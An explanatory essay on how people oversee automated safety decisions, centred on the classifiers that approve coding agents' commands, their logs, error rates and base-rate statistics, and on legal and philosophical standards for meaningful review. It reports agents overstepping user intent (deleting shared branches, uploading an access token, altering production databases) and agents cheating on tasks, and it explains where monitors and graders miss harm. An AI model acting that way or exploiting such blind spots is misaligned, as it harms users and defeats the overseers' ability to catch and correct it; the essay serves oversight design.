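# Human Oversight of Automated Safety Decisions: What Statistics Let Reviewers See

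## What does the human overseer of an automated safety decision see?

An automated safety decision is a decision by software to allow, block or restrict an action, an output or a user to prevent harm. A company that uses a coding agent (an AI system that writes programs and runs commands on a computer) may have a second AI model block commands that look destructive. A chatbot provider may filter answers so that a user who asks for help with a biological weapon gets a refusal. A social media platform may run every new post through a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and remove the posts it labels as fraud or abuse. In all three examples the software acts first, and often no person reviews the decision.

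People are still responsible for these systems, and they oversee them in two ways. In case-by-case review, a person examines single decisions before or after they take effect, such as when a developer approves a command or a moderator rereads a removed post because its author appealed. In aggregate review, a person examines figures that summarise many decisions, such as the share of commands that the software blocked last week. In both, reviewers can only use the information the system shows them. Coding agents are a good case to study because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a lot of detail about how their approval systems work.

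### One command through auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running most commands or changing most files, and users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats this rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides whether to approve actions instead. According to the December 2026 edition of the manual page *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode.

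Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, some stored on the user's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

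The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* puts written rules first in the order of checks. A deny rule stops a matching command, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule normally lets the command run immediately, without the classifier. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Narrow ones stay in force, though Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says they can still let a destructive argument through unexamined. If no rule matches the delete command, Claude Code next checks whether the action only reads, or only edits files in the working directory, since most such actions run without further review. Deleting branches on a shared server does neither, so the command goes to the classifier.

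The classifier's input consists of the user's messages, the agent's earlier commands (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. In the March design, a fast filter answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass the filter and run. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second decision replaces the first.

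The classifier blocks the delete command. The built-in rules treat deleting remote branches as destructive and allow it only if the user has named the operation and its target. "Clean up old branches" is too vague to meet that requirement, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

After a block, the agent receives the denial and looks for another route. Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run, where there is no user to ask, the March version ended the process when it reached either limit. By September, Claude Code refused the action and let the agent continue, so a whole run could pass without any human involvement.

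Only blocks trigger the return to the user. If the classifier allows a harmful command, neither count goes up, and the count of consecutive blocks resets to zero, as it does after any allowed action.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. In Auto-review mode, a separate reviewer agent examines only the actions that need permission to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer path after 4 of the denials, and in the other 3 cases it stopped and returned to the user. Under manual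 approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

Codex's reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI's manual page, *Auto-review*, lists the results of earlier commands among the reviewer's inputs, and the reviewer returns a written rationale. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The two companies disagree about whether to include command results, which provide context but can also carry an attacker's text. For the human overseer, though, the two designs are much the same, because denials prompt the overseer's involvement in both. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that harm done inside the sandbox never reaches the reviewer.

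### What a decision leaves behind, and for whom

"The overseer" is usually several people. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, people watch single outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs; the paper's example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch how the system behaves over many cases and then retrain or redesign it, or change how others use it. In compliance oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand that the developer retrain a model. One person may hold more than one of these roles.

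In a Claude Code session, the real-time overseer is the developer at the keyboard, if there is one. After a block, a short notice near the input box gives the tool's name and a reason. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, the reason is the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier now scores severity on an internal scale instead of writing an explanation. Neither the notice nor the list of recent denials shows the command. The list identifies a shell command by the agent's own description of it, which is awkward because the agent is the party under review. The full command is in the conversation, though the developer sometimes has to expand a summary line to see it. From there the developer can retry the action or add a rule.

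All of this concerns flagged cases, which the system stopped or escalated. The developer gets no notice of passed cases, which the system let through. They can scroll back to find one, but would need a reason to look.

Systemic oversight falls partly to the organisation's administrators, who write the rules and list the servers that the classifier should trust, and partly to the engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI who tune the models. Administrators can export a log in which, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, each permission decision has an entry with the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a source. The source "config" covers decisions that Claude Code made automatically because of an allow rule, a deny rule, the active permission mode or the tool being inherently safe, and the entry does not record which of these applied. "Config" also covers some cases in which the request for a person's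 approval failed. The log omits the text of the command unless an administrator has switched on detailed logging. By default, a routine test run under an allow rule and a destructive deletion that the classifier passed would both be logged as "Bash" (the shell tool), "accept" and "config".

Administrators can turn on detailed logging, which adds the commands, up to a length limit. Anthropic also lets organisations attach a script to auto mode. The script runs at every denial, including denials in which the classifier returned no verdict, which don't appear in the developer's list. These additions make the log longer, but it still doesn't record whether an action was harmful.

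At a higher level, the overseer sees counts instead of individual entries. Dynatrace's *Claude Code agent monitoring*, a vendor's product page, describes a dashboard that shows permission decisions alongside tool calls, success rates and durations, near the tiles for spending and active time. OpenAI's production figures for Auto-review include the rates of escalation, approval and rejection, the added delay, user overrides and the commands most often reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues fairly describe these as measures of friction, since they show how much the reviewer hinders the work. To study the dangerous actions that the reviewer misses, OpenAI relies on staged attacks by people and by AI systems. Anthropic has also examined real sessions, using a model to grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Those sessions came only from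 accounts that had agreed to such use, and only from the ones that its safety systems had already flagged.

A compliance officer mostly gets the same export. By default, the log doesn't include the content of commands, which the officer would need to determine whether the agent broke a contractual duty, for example by copying a customer's data to an outside server.

The other two kinds of decision, refusals and post removals, leave similar records. When Claude refuses a request, Claude Code can log the refusal as a separate event, with the model and attempt number. Recording the subject of the refusal, such as cyberattacks or biology, again requires detailed logging. Some of the logged refusals never reached a user, because the server retried the request on another model. If the model answers a request it should have refused, the log shows only an ordinary request. An author whose harmless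 post is removed has a reason to appeal, and if the platform sends appeals to a moderator, a person then reads the case. A harmful post that stays up prompts no such appeal, though a reader may report it.

### Four outcomes

A decision of this kind has four possible outcomes, because a case is either harmful or harmless and the system either blocks it or lets it through. Two of these outcomes are errors. A false positive is a harmless case that the system blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that it blocks. A false negative is a harmful case that the system lets through, and the false-negative rate is the share of all harmful cases that it lets through. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when they appear side by side.

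A third quantity, the base rate, matters just as much. It is the share of all cases that are truly harmful. The table's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is made up, as is its total. The error rates, 0.4% for false positives and 17% for false negatives, are the ones Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026. The false negative rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions.

**Invented illustration: 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful**

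| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 4,000 (false positives) | about 4,083 |
| Let through | 17 (false negatives) | about 995,900 | about 995,917 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches 83 of the 100 harmful actions, and yet only about 2% of its blocks are right (83 out of 4,083). Both statements describe the same classifier. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, then

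share of blocks that are right = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If the base rate rises to 1 in 100 and the classifier stays the same, the share of blocked commands that are harmful rises from 2% to about 68%. An administrator who reads blocked commands and finds nearly all of them harmless has therefore learned something about the mix of cases, but little about how well the classifier catches harmful ones.

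Filling in the table also requires a reference label for each case, which is the judgement treated as correct when counting the system's errors. The label can't be the classifier's own verdict, because then the classifier would never be wrong. For the 52 dangerous actions, Anthropic used sessions in which an employee had refused the action or in which it was noticed afterwards. Even then, the label may depend on facts outside the log. For example, only the user with the old branches knows whether they wanted them deleted from the shared server. If they did, the block was a false positive.

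In real use, the overseer isn't told which actions are harmful. A complete log gives the totals, 4,083 blocked actions and 995,917 passed ones. To split the blocked actions into 83 harmful and 4,000 harmless, someone has to judge all 4,083, which is tedious but possible. The 17 harmful actions that passed are harder to find, because they are only about 1 in 58,600 of the passed actions and the log marks them "accept" like the rest.

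## What makes human review meaningful?

An administrator could read that log every month without finding any of the 17 harmful actions, and the system would still formally have a human reviewer. Researchers and lawmakers who want more than this usually ask for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two words as synonyms and define them by the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

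Most of their examples are people who watch a system while it runs, such as a worker beside a factory robot. Someone who reads monthly figures also oversees a system, but fares quite differently on the four conditions.

### Four conditions and two reviewers

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a decision that the workplace ignores. A developer who gets a prompt before a command runs has causal power, because a "no" stops the command. Other case reviewers have this power only in theory. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined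 how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The reader of monthly figures can't change any decision in the report. If an agent deleted the wrong branches on the 3rd, stopping it on the 31st is too late. But with the authority to change the rule, the threshold or the model, this reader could affect thousands of later decisions, while a case reviewer affects one. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

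Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. A reviewer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge doesn't have to be complete. A case reviewer can usually examine the command or the post itself but may still lack a deciding fact, such as whether the user wanted the branches deleted from the shared server.

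The monthly reader does much worse here, at least on rare errors. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Counts of blocked and passed commands don't meet the first precondition because they don't show harm, so reading them more carefully wouldn't help.

Some failures, however, are visible only to a reviewer who reads the monthly statistics. Gaube and colleagues note that some signals emerge only in aggregate, and they give fairness between groups as something overseers monitor across many decisions. Suppose a platform's classifier removes posts in one dialect at twice the rate of posts in another. A moderator who reads posts one at a time could find each removal a close call and never notice the pattern. A reviewer with a table of removal rates by dialect would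 see the difference and could investigate whether it was unfair.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. In practice, much of this depends on attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Approving an accurate agent's commands is similarly uneventful, and inattention may explain the reflexive clicking that Anthropic suspects among Claude Code's users. Reviewers also need time, yet the EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to judge each flagged item.

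Someone who reviews monthly figures is better placed to exercise self-control than someone who answers approval prompts all day. Nobody needs an answer within seconds, so the reviewer can put the report down, ask a colleague and come back to it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to the design of the overseer's job, which should be stimulating and leave room for autonomy. Answering approval prompts all day provides little stimulation or autonomy.

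Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, as when a hiring manager has to choose the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. The developer who approves the agent's commands has a similar conflict, because they also want the job finished. Holding reviewers to account can also backfire, because they may let a bad output stand if they must file a report after every override.

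Targets can also distort how people review monthly statistics. An administrator whose target is fewer interruptions will read a falling block rate as good news. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

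Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a person whom an organisation names as overseer isn't morally responsible for the harm if they lack the relevant facts or the power to act. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. These perceptions are consistent with the theory, though they don't establish who was responsible.

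A practical weakness of the definition is that its key words, "sufficient" and "fitting", have no threshold. Sterz and colleagues leave them vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different levels of knowledge and control. Two auditors could therefore apply the same four conditions to the same reviewer and disagree.

### Judging review by its results

Gaube and colleagues instead assess effectiveness by the reduced likelihood and severity of harm. This is a comparison, and one way to write it is

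effect of review = expected harm without review − expected harm with review,

where expected harm adds up, over everything that could go wrong, the probability of each harm times its severity. An attentive and honest administrator who reads only blocked commands may meet all four conditions for those commands, and still do nothing about the harmful ones that passed. The second term also includes any harm that the reviewer causes, for example by unblocking a command that the classifier was right to stop.

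Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve the reduction. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which is roughly what happens when Claude Code returns to the user after repeated blocks. In error detection, the person has to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person has to correct the system's errors and leave its good decisions alone, well enough that the two together outperform either alone. Finding any of the 17 harmful actions would require error detection, because the system did not hand them over to a person.

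The results-based definition is hard to apply because the effect of review is hard to measure. Nobody can observe the same month both with and without review, and serious harms may be too rare to compare across months. Organisations need something they can check sooner.

An older philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, was partly a response to the debate about autonomous weapons. It proposes two conditions, neither of which requires a person to watch the system. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and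 appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

The classifier that blocked the branch deletion tracked one good reason, which is that software shouldn't destroy colleagues' work because of a vague request. But if the user did want the shared branches deleted, the classifier failed to track the user's reasons. An administrator can improve tracking by changing the rules, without having examined that case. So aggregate review can contribute to human control in this sense, perhaps more than a tired developer responding to a prompt can.

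The tracing condition is harder for the administrator to satisfy, because someone who has seen only counts of "accept" and "reject" doesn't know how often the classifier misses a harmful action. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that rate, so they are better candidates for the person to whom decisions are traced.

### What the law requires

Most legal standards do not measure results. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) sorted 41 policy documents from around the world into three groups. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

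The best-known rule in the first group is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With several exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the rule doesn't apply if a human is involved in any way. But the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said in guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice also read the rule broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

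The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the regulators' reading into the statute. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets a minister specify what does or doesn't count. The test concerns the quality of a person's involvement and doesn't address whether that involvement catches mistakes. It also applies to each decision, so reading even good monthly figures wouldn't satisfy it.

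Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to results. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
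- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in this list, but little about intentions. They also object that it mentions the system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much to a reviewer. They read "effectively" as setting a minimum threshold, so a provider couldn't comply simply by adding a stop button. Even so, the list describes what an overseer is able to do and doesn't include a measure of how often overseers succeed.

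Nobody can enforce Article 14 yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish technical standards. Providers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply, so the standards will determine much of what "effective" means in practice.

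California's SB 947 was signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss employees. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

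The reviewer's conclusion therefore has a legal consequence, which is more than Article 22 or 22A provides. But the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty warehouse scanner lowers a worker's productivity score, a manager who checks the scanner's records will find the same low count and can sign off in good faith. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed in June required an independent investigation, but the legislature dropped this requirement from the final law. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* adds that the law does not define "primarily relies", a gap that litigation will probably test.

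On a literal reading, Article 22 tests whether a human is present, Article 22A tests the quality of the involvement, Article 14 tests what overseers are able to do, and SB 947 gives effect to the reviewer's conclusion. None of the four provisions requires anyone to measure how many wrong decisions the reviewer catches. They also leave out many automated safety decisions. A blocked shell command has no legal or similarly significant effect on a person, although an account ban might. SB 947 expressly excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software and tools that manage identity and access. For a coding agent, these laws are mostly useful as models for a possible standard.

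### Does a review requirement make matters worse?

Green argues that human oversight policies can cause harm, because evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. If so, requiring human review gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and lawmakers permit algorithms they would otherwise have rejected.

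Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about its accuracy.

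The policies also shift blame onto the people who operate the systems. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the technology vendors blamed the operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy and use such a system bear more of the responsibility than the detective who trusted it.

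Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it should justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with laypeople, then experiments with the professionals who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. Without evidence that the oversight works, the agency should not incorporate the algorithm into human decision-making.

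The premise about human ability is the weakest part of the argument, because the evidence is less consistent than the conclusion requires. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite the same study and describe the research overall as mixed. But the case for asking for evidence first requires only that people often fail and that nobody can tell in advance which arrangement will work.

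Green's critique is also narrower than its title suggests. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction, so the critique applies to case-by-case review. The proposed remedy includes aggregate review, since agencies would have to track overrides and check them for racial disparities. But aggregate review can also create false security, because an untested dashboard can reassure a board of directors as easily as a reviewer's signature can.

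The EDPS agrees with much of the diagnosis but thinks organisations can fix many of the problems. They can give reviewers more time, show them real system failures during training, and protect them from reprisals when they override a decision. They can also ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the system's output, or have a second person decide independently. For systems that make too many decisions to check each one, the EDPS suggests sampling, with higher rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It acknowledges that sampling may reveal harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case.

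Green anticipated some of these repairs and doubts that they go far enough. Training can weaken automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong outputs. The EDPS cites research with the same finding about explanations. It also concedes that human oversight alone can't fix an inherently flawed system, and concludes that institutions should add public evaluation and approval before deployment. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much to expect from better training and design when the system itself is reasonably sound. Green calls this an open empirical question, and the EDPS asks for standard metrics of oversight performance, so both positions support measuring how well oversight works.

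### A working test

Whether human review is meaningful in a real arrangement depends mostly on whether the reviewer would see something different if the system were failing, and whether they could then change the system.

The first question has a simple statistical form. Take whatever the reviewer sees, such as a monthly report, and compare two probabilities:

probability of this report if the system is failing ÷ probability of this report if the system is working.

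A report that is about equally likely whether the classifier is working or faulty is almost no evidence either way, however detailed it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of a month's 1,000,000 actions are harmful and the classifier blocks about 4,083 actions in total. If a faulty update doubles the share of harmful actions the classifier misses, from 17% to 34%, the number of blocks falls to about 4,066. Reviewers couldn't detect that drop of 17 from the monthly count, because if blocks occur independently of one another, chance alone typically moves the count by about 64 (the square root of 4,083). Even if the classifier missed all 100 harmful actions, the count would fall only to about 4,000, which could still occur in an ordinary month.

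Suppose engineers also send the classifier 100 seeded test cases each month. These are harmful commands with a known right answer, set up so that they can't do any damage. The classifier misses about 17 of them before the update, give or take 4, and about 34 afterwards. Reviewers would find it hard to overlook the same 17 extra misses that weren't noticeable in the block count.

The second question covers authority and time. An administrator passes if, after seeing the jump from 17 to 34, they can restore the old version or return to manual approval, and fails if they can only mention the jump at the next quarterly meeting. Neither question covers self-control or fitting intentions, so an arrangement can pass both and still fail because the reviewer is exhausted or would prefer not to know. An organisation therefore also has to measure what its reviewers do.

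How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of whether their review is meaningful. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it that often, but so would a reviewer who rejected one recommendation in twenty without reading any of them. Some official guidance, Green notes, treats too much agreement as a sign that decisions are really automated, but a reviewer could satisfy that guidance by overriding cases at random.

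A better measure is the reviewer's catch rate on seeded test cases. If an organisation adds 20 wrong decisions to a reviewer's queue and the reviewer rejects 18, the catch rate is 90%. The queue should also include seeded decisions that are right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a catch rate of 100%. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers mustn't be able to spot them by their format.

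Other indicators check the reviewer's influence more directly. An organisation can give a sample of overridden cases to a second reviewer, who doesn't know which answer came from the machine, and count how many overrides improved the decision. It can record how many of the errors reviewers report lead to a changed outcome or rule, and how long this takes. To test the people who read the monthly figures, it can add the results of a deliberately weakened classifier to one month's report without telling them, and see whether anyone asks what happened.

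## What can summary figures show, and what do they hide?

Monthly totals can reveal differences between groups and drift, a change over time in how a system decides. They can also show that a system keeps blocking the same kind of harmless request, which each affected user experiences as isolated bad luck. They are a poor way to find rare misses.

Anthropic's account bans are an example of drift. The company uses classifiers to detect policy violations, and banned users can appeal. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, so 3.3% of appeals succeeded. For January to June 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, which raised the success rate to 10.6%.

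A moderator who handled 30 appeals in each half-year would have overturned about one ban in the first and three in the second, which could easily be chance. Over hundreds of thousands of appeals, chance isn't a serious explanation. Users also didn't become more likely to appeal, since there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in both periods. An overseer who saw these totals would know to ask what caused the change, but couldn't tell from the totals alone. The classifiers may have become less accurate, the people who decide appeals may have become more lenient, or Anthropic may have started banning a different kind of account.

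### Accuracy and approval rates

Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it is close to useless when harm is rare. In the invented example of 1,000,000 actions, the classifier correctly judges 83 of the 100 harmful actions and about 995,900 of the harmless ones, so it is 99.6% accurate. A program that allows everything misses all 100 harmful actions but is 99.99% accurate.

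With *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *m* for the false-negative rate, as before,

accuracy = 1 − [*bm* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The term *bm* stands for missed harm and the term (1 − *b*)*f* for needless blocks. In the example, 17 of about 4,017 errors are misses, so they hardly affect accuracy. If an update halved the false-positive rate but made the classifier miss all 100 harmful actions, its accuracy would rise to 99.8%.

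Allowing everything is more accurate than using the classifier whenever fewer than half of the blocks are right, that is, whenever *b*(1 − *m*) is smaller than (1 − *b*)*f*. In the example, only 2% are right. Most people would still want the classifier, because accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, and they consider a wiped database worse than a needlessly blocked command. The classifier stops 83 harmful actions and blocks 4,000 harmless ones, so it is worth having if an average harmful action is more than about 48 times as bad as a needless block.

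Approval rates have a similar weakness. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer denies that one and approves 99.9% of requests, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later that year it reported 97%. Users may have started reading the prompts less, or the agent may have improved and made fewer requests that users objected to. Reflexive clicking is a plausible explanation for rates this high, but the rates alone can't confirm it, because they don't show how many of the approved requests were harmful.

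### Misses and their severity

An overseer who distrusts rates might instead read all 4,083 blocked cases. The overseer could then estimate the false-positive rate by dividing the 4,000 wrong blocks by the million actions in the log, since nearly all of those actions are harmless.

Reviewing only blocked cases would leave the false-negative rate unknown. The same blocked cases could come from a month with 100 harmful actions, of which the classifier missed 17 (a false-negative rate of 17%), or from a month with 1,000, of which it missed 917 (about 92%). To tell the two apart, someone has to examine passed cases or test the classifier with harmful ones.

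Even a correct false-negative rate gives every miss the same weight, regardless of how serious it is. Anthropic's incident log includes deleted branches, an engineer's access token that an agent uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to alter a production database, which holds the live data a service depends on. A classifier that missed 17 deletions of stale branches would have the same rate as one that missed 17 attempts to alter production databases, if both were tested on the same number of actions they should have caught.

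Percentages can also make a frequent problem look small. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks that give them the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, the lowest in the test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. An agent that had 100 chances to cheat each day would cheat about once a day at the lower rate and about four times a day at the higher one.

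### Who decides what counts as an error?

Every error rate compares the system's decisions with reference labels, which someone has to supply. Nobody can judge a million actions by hand, so developers often use another AI model to grade them. For instance, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind used automated raters to look for several kinds of behaviour in a model's reasoning and answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They warn that many of the positives are probably false.

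When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate in the grader is enough to make the count of missed harmful actions far too high. If the grader wrongly labels 0.1% of the 995,900 harmless passed actions as harmful, it adds almost 1,000 false misses to the 17 real ones.

A grader that resembles the classifier can distort the count in the other direction, because the two may miss the same cases. Suppose the grader raises no false alarms, confirms the 83 correct blocks and detects only 2 of the 17 misses. The measured false-negative rate is then 2 out of 85, or 2.4%, although the true rate is 17%.

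OpenAI built both Auto-review and a separate monitor for its internal coding sessions on the same model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the company used the monitor to grade Auto-review, the monitor could count the approval of a harmful action as correct because both systems tend to misjudge the same actions.

People also mislabel cases. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives. Such a mistake counts a correct warning as an error by the checking system, which gives the operators a reason to make the system less sensitive.

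### The published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for the software that approves their coding agents' actions. They measured quite different things.

| | Auto mode (Anthropic, March 2026) | Auto-review (OpenAI, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or approved actions | 0.4% blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% denied, out of real requests that users had approved |
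| Overeager actions (the agent goes beyond what the user wanted) | 17% missed, out of 52 real cases | 9.7% missed, synthetic cases |
| Other harmful actions | 5.7% missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 0.7% missed, synthetic prompt injections in three categories |

Auto mode's figures result from a trade-off between its two stages. The fast filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the slower stage reduces needless blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In the invented million actions, it spares about 81,000 harmless actions and lets about ten more harmful ones through. Overall accuracy rises from 91.5% to 99.6%, while misses more than double. This may well be a good trade, since many users would switch off a tool that blocked one harmless command in twelve, but nobody could judge it from the accuracy figure.

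The sample of 52 harmful actions includes only those that someone noticed. If the classifier is more likely to miss the unnoticed ones, the true false-negative rate is above 17%. The confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the sample) is also wide because the sample is so small.

Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate on 52 real actions separately from its results on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and called 17% "the honest number". Pooling the two sets would have made the result look better, with a miss rate of about 6%.

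The most useful finding for an administrator came from reading the misses. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent then tried to overwrite the code's history. An administrator who knows this can write a rule that blocks such commands however the user phrases the request, but couldn't have learned to do so from the 17% figure alone.

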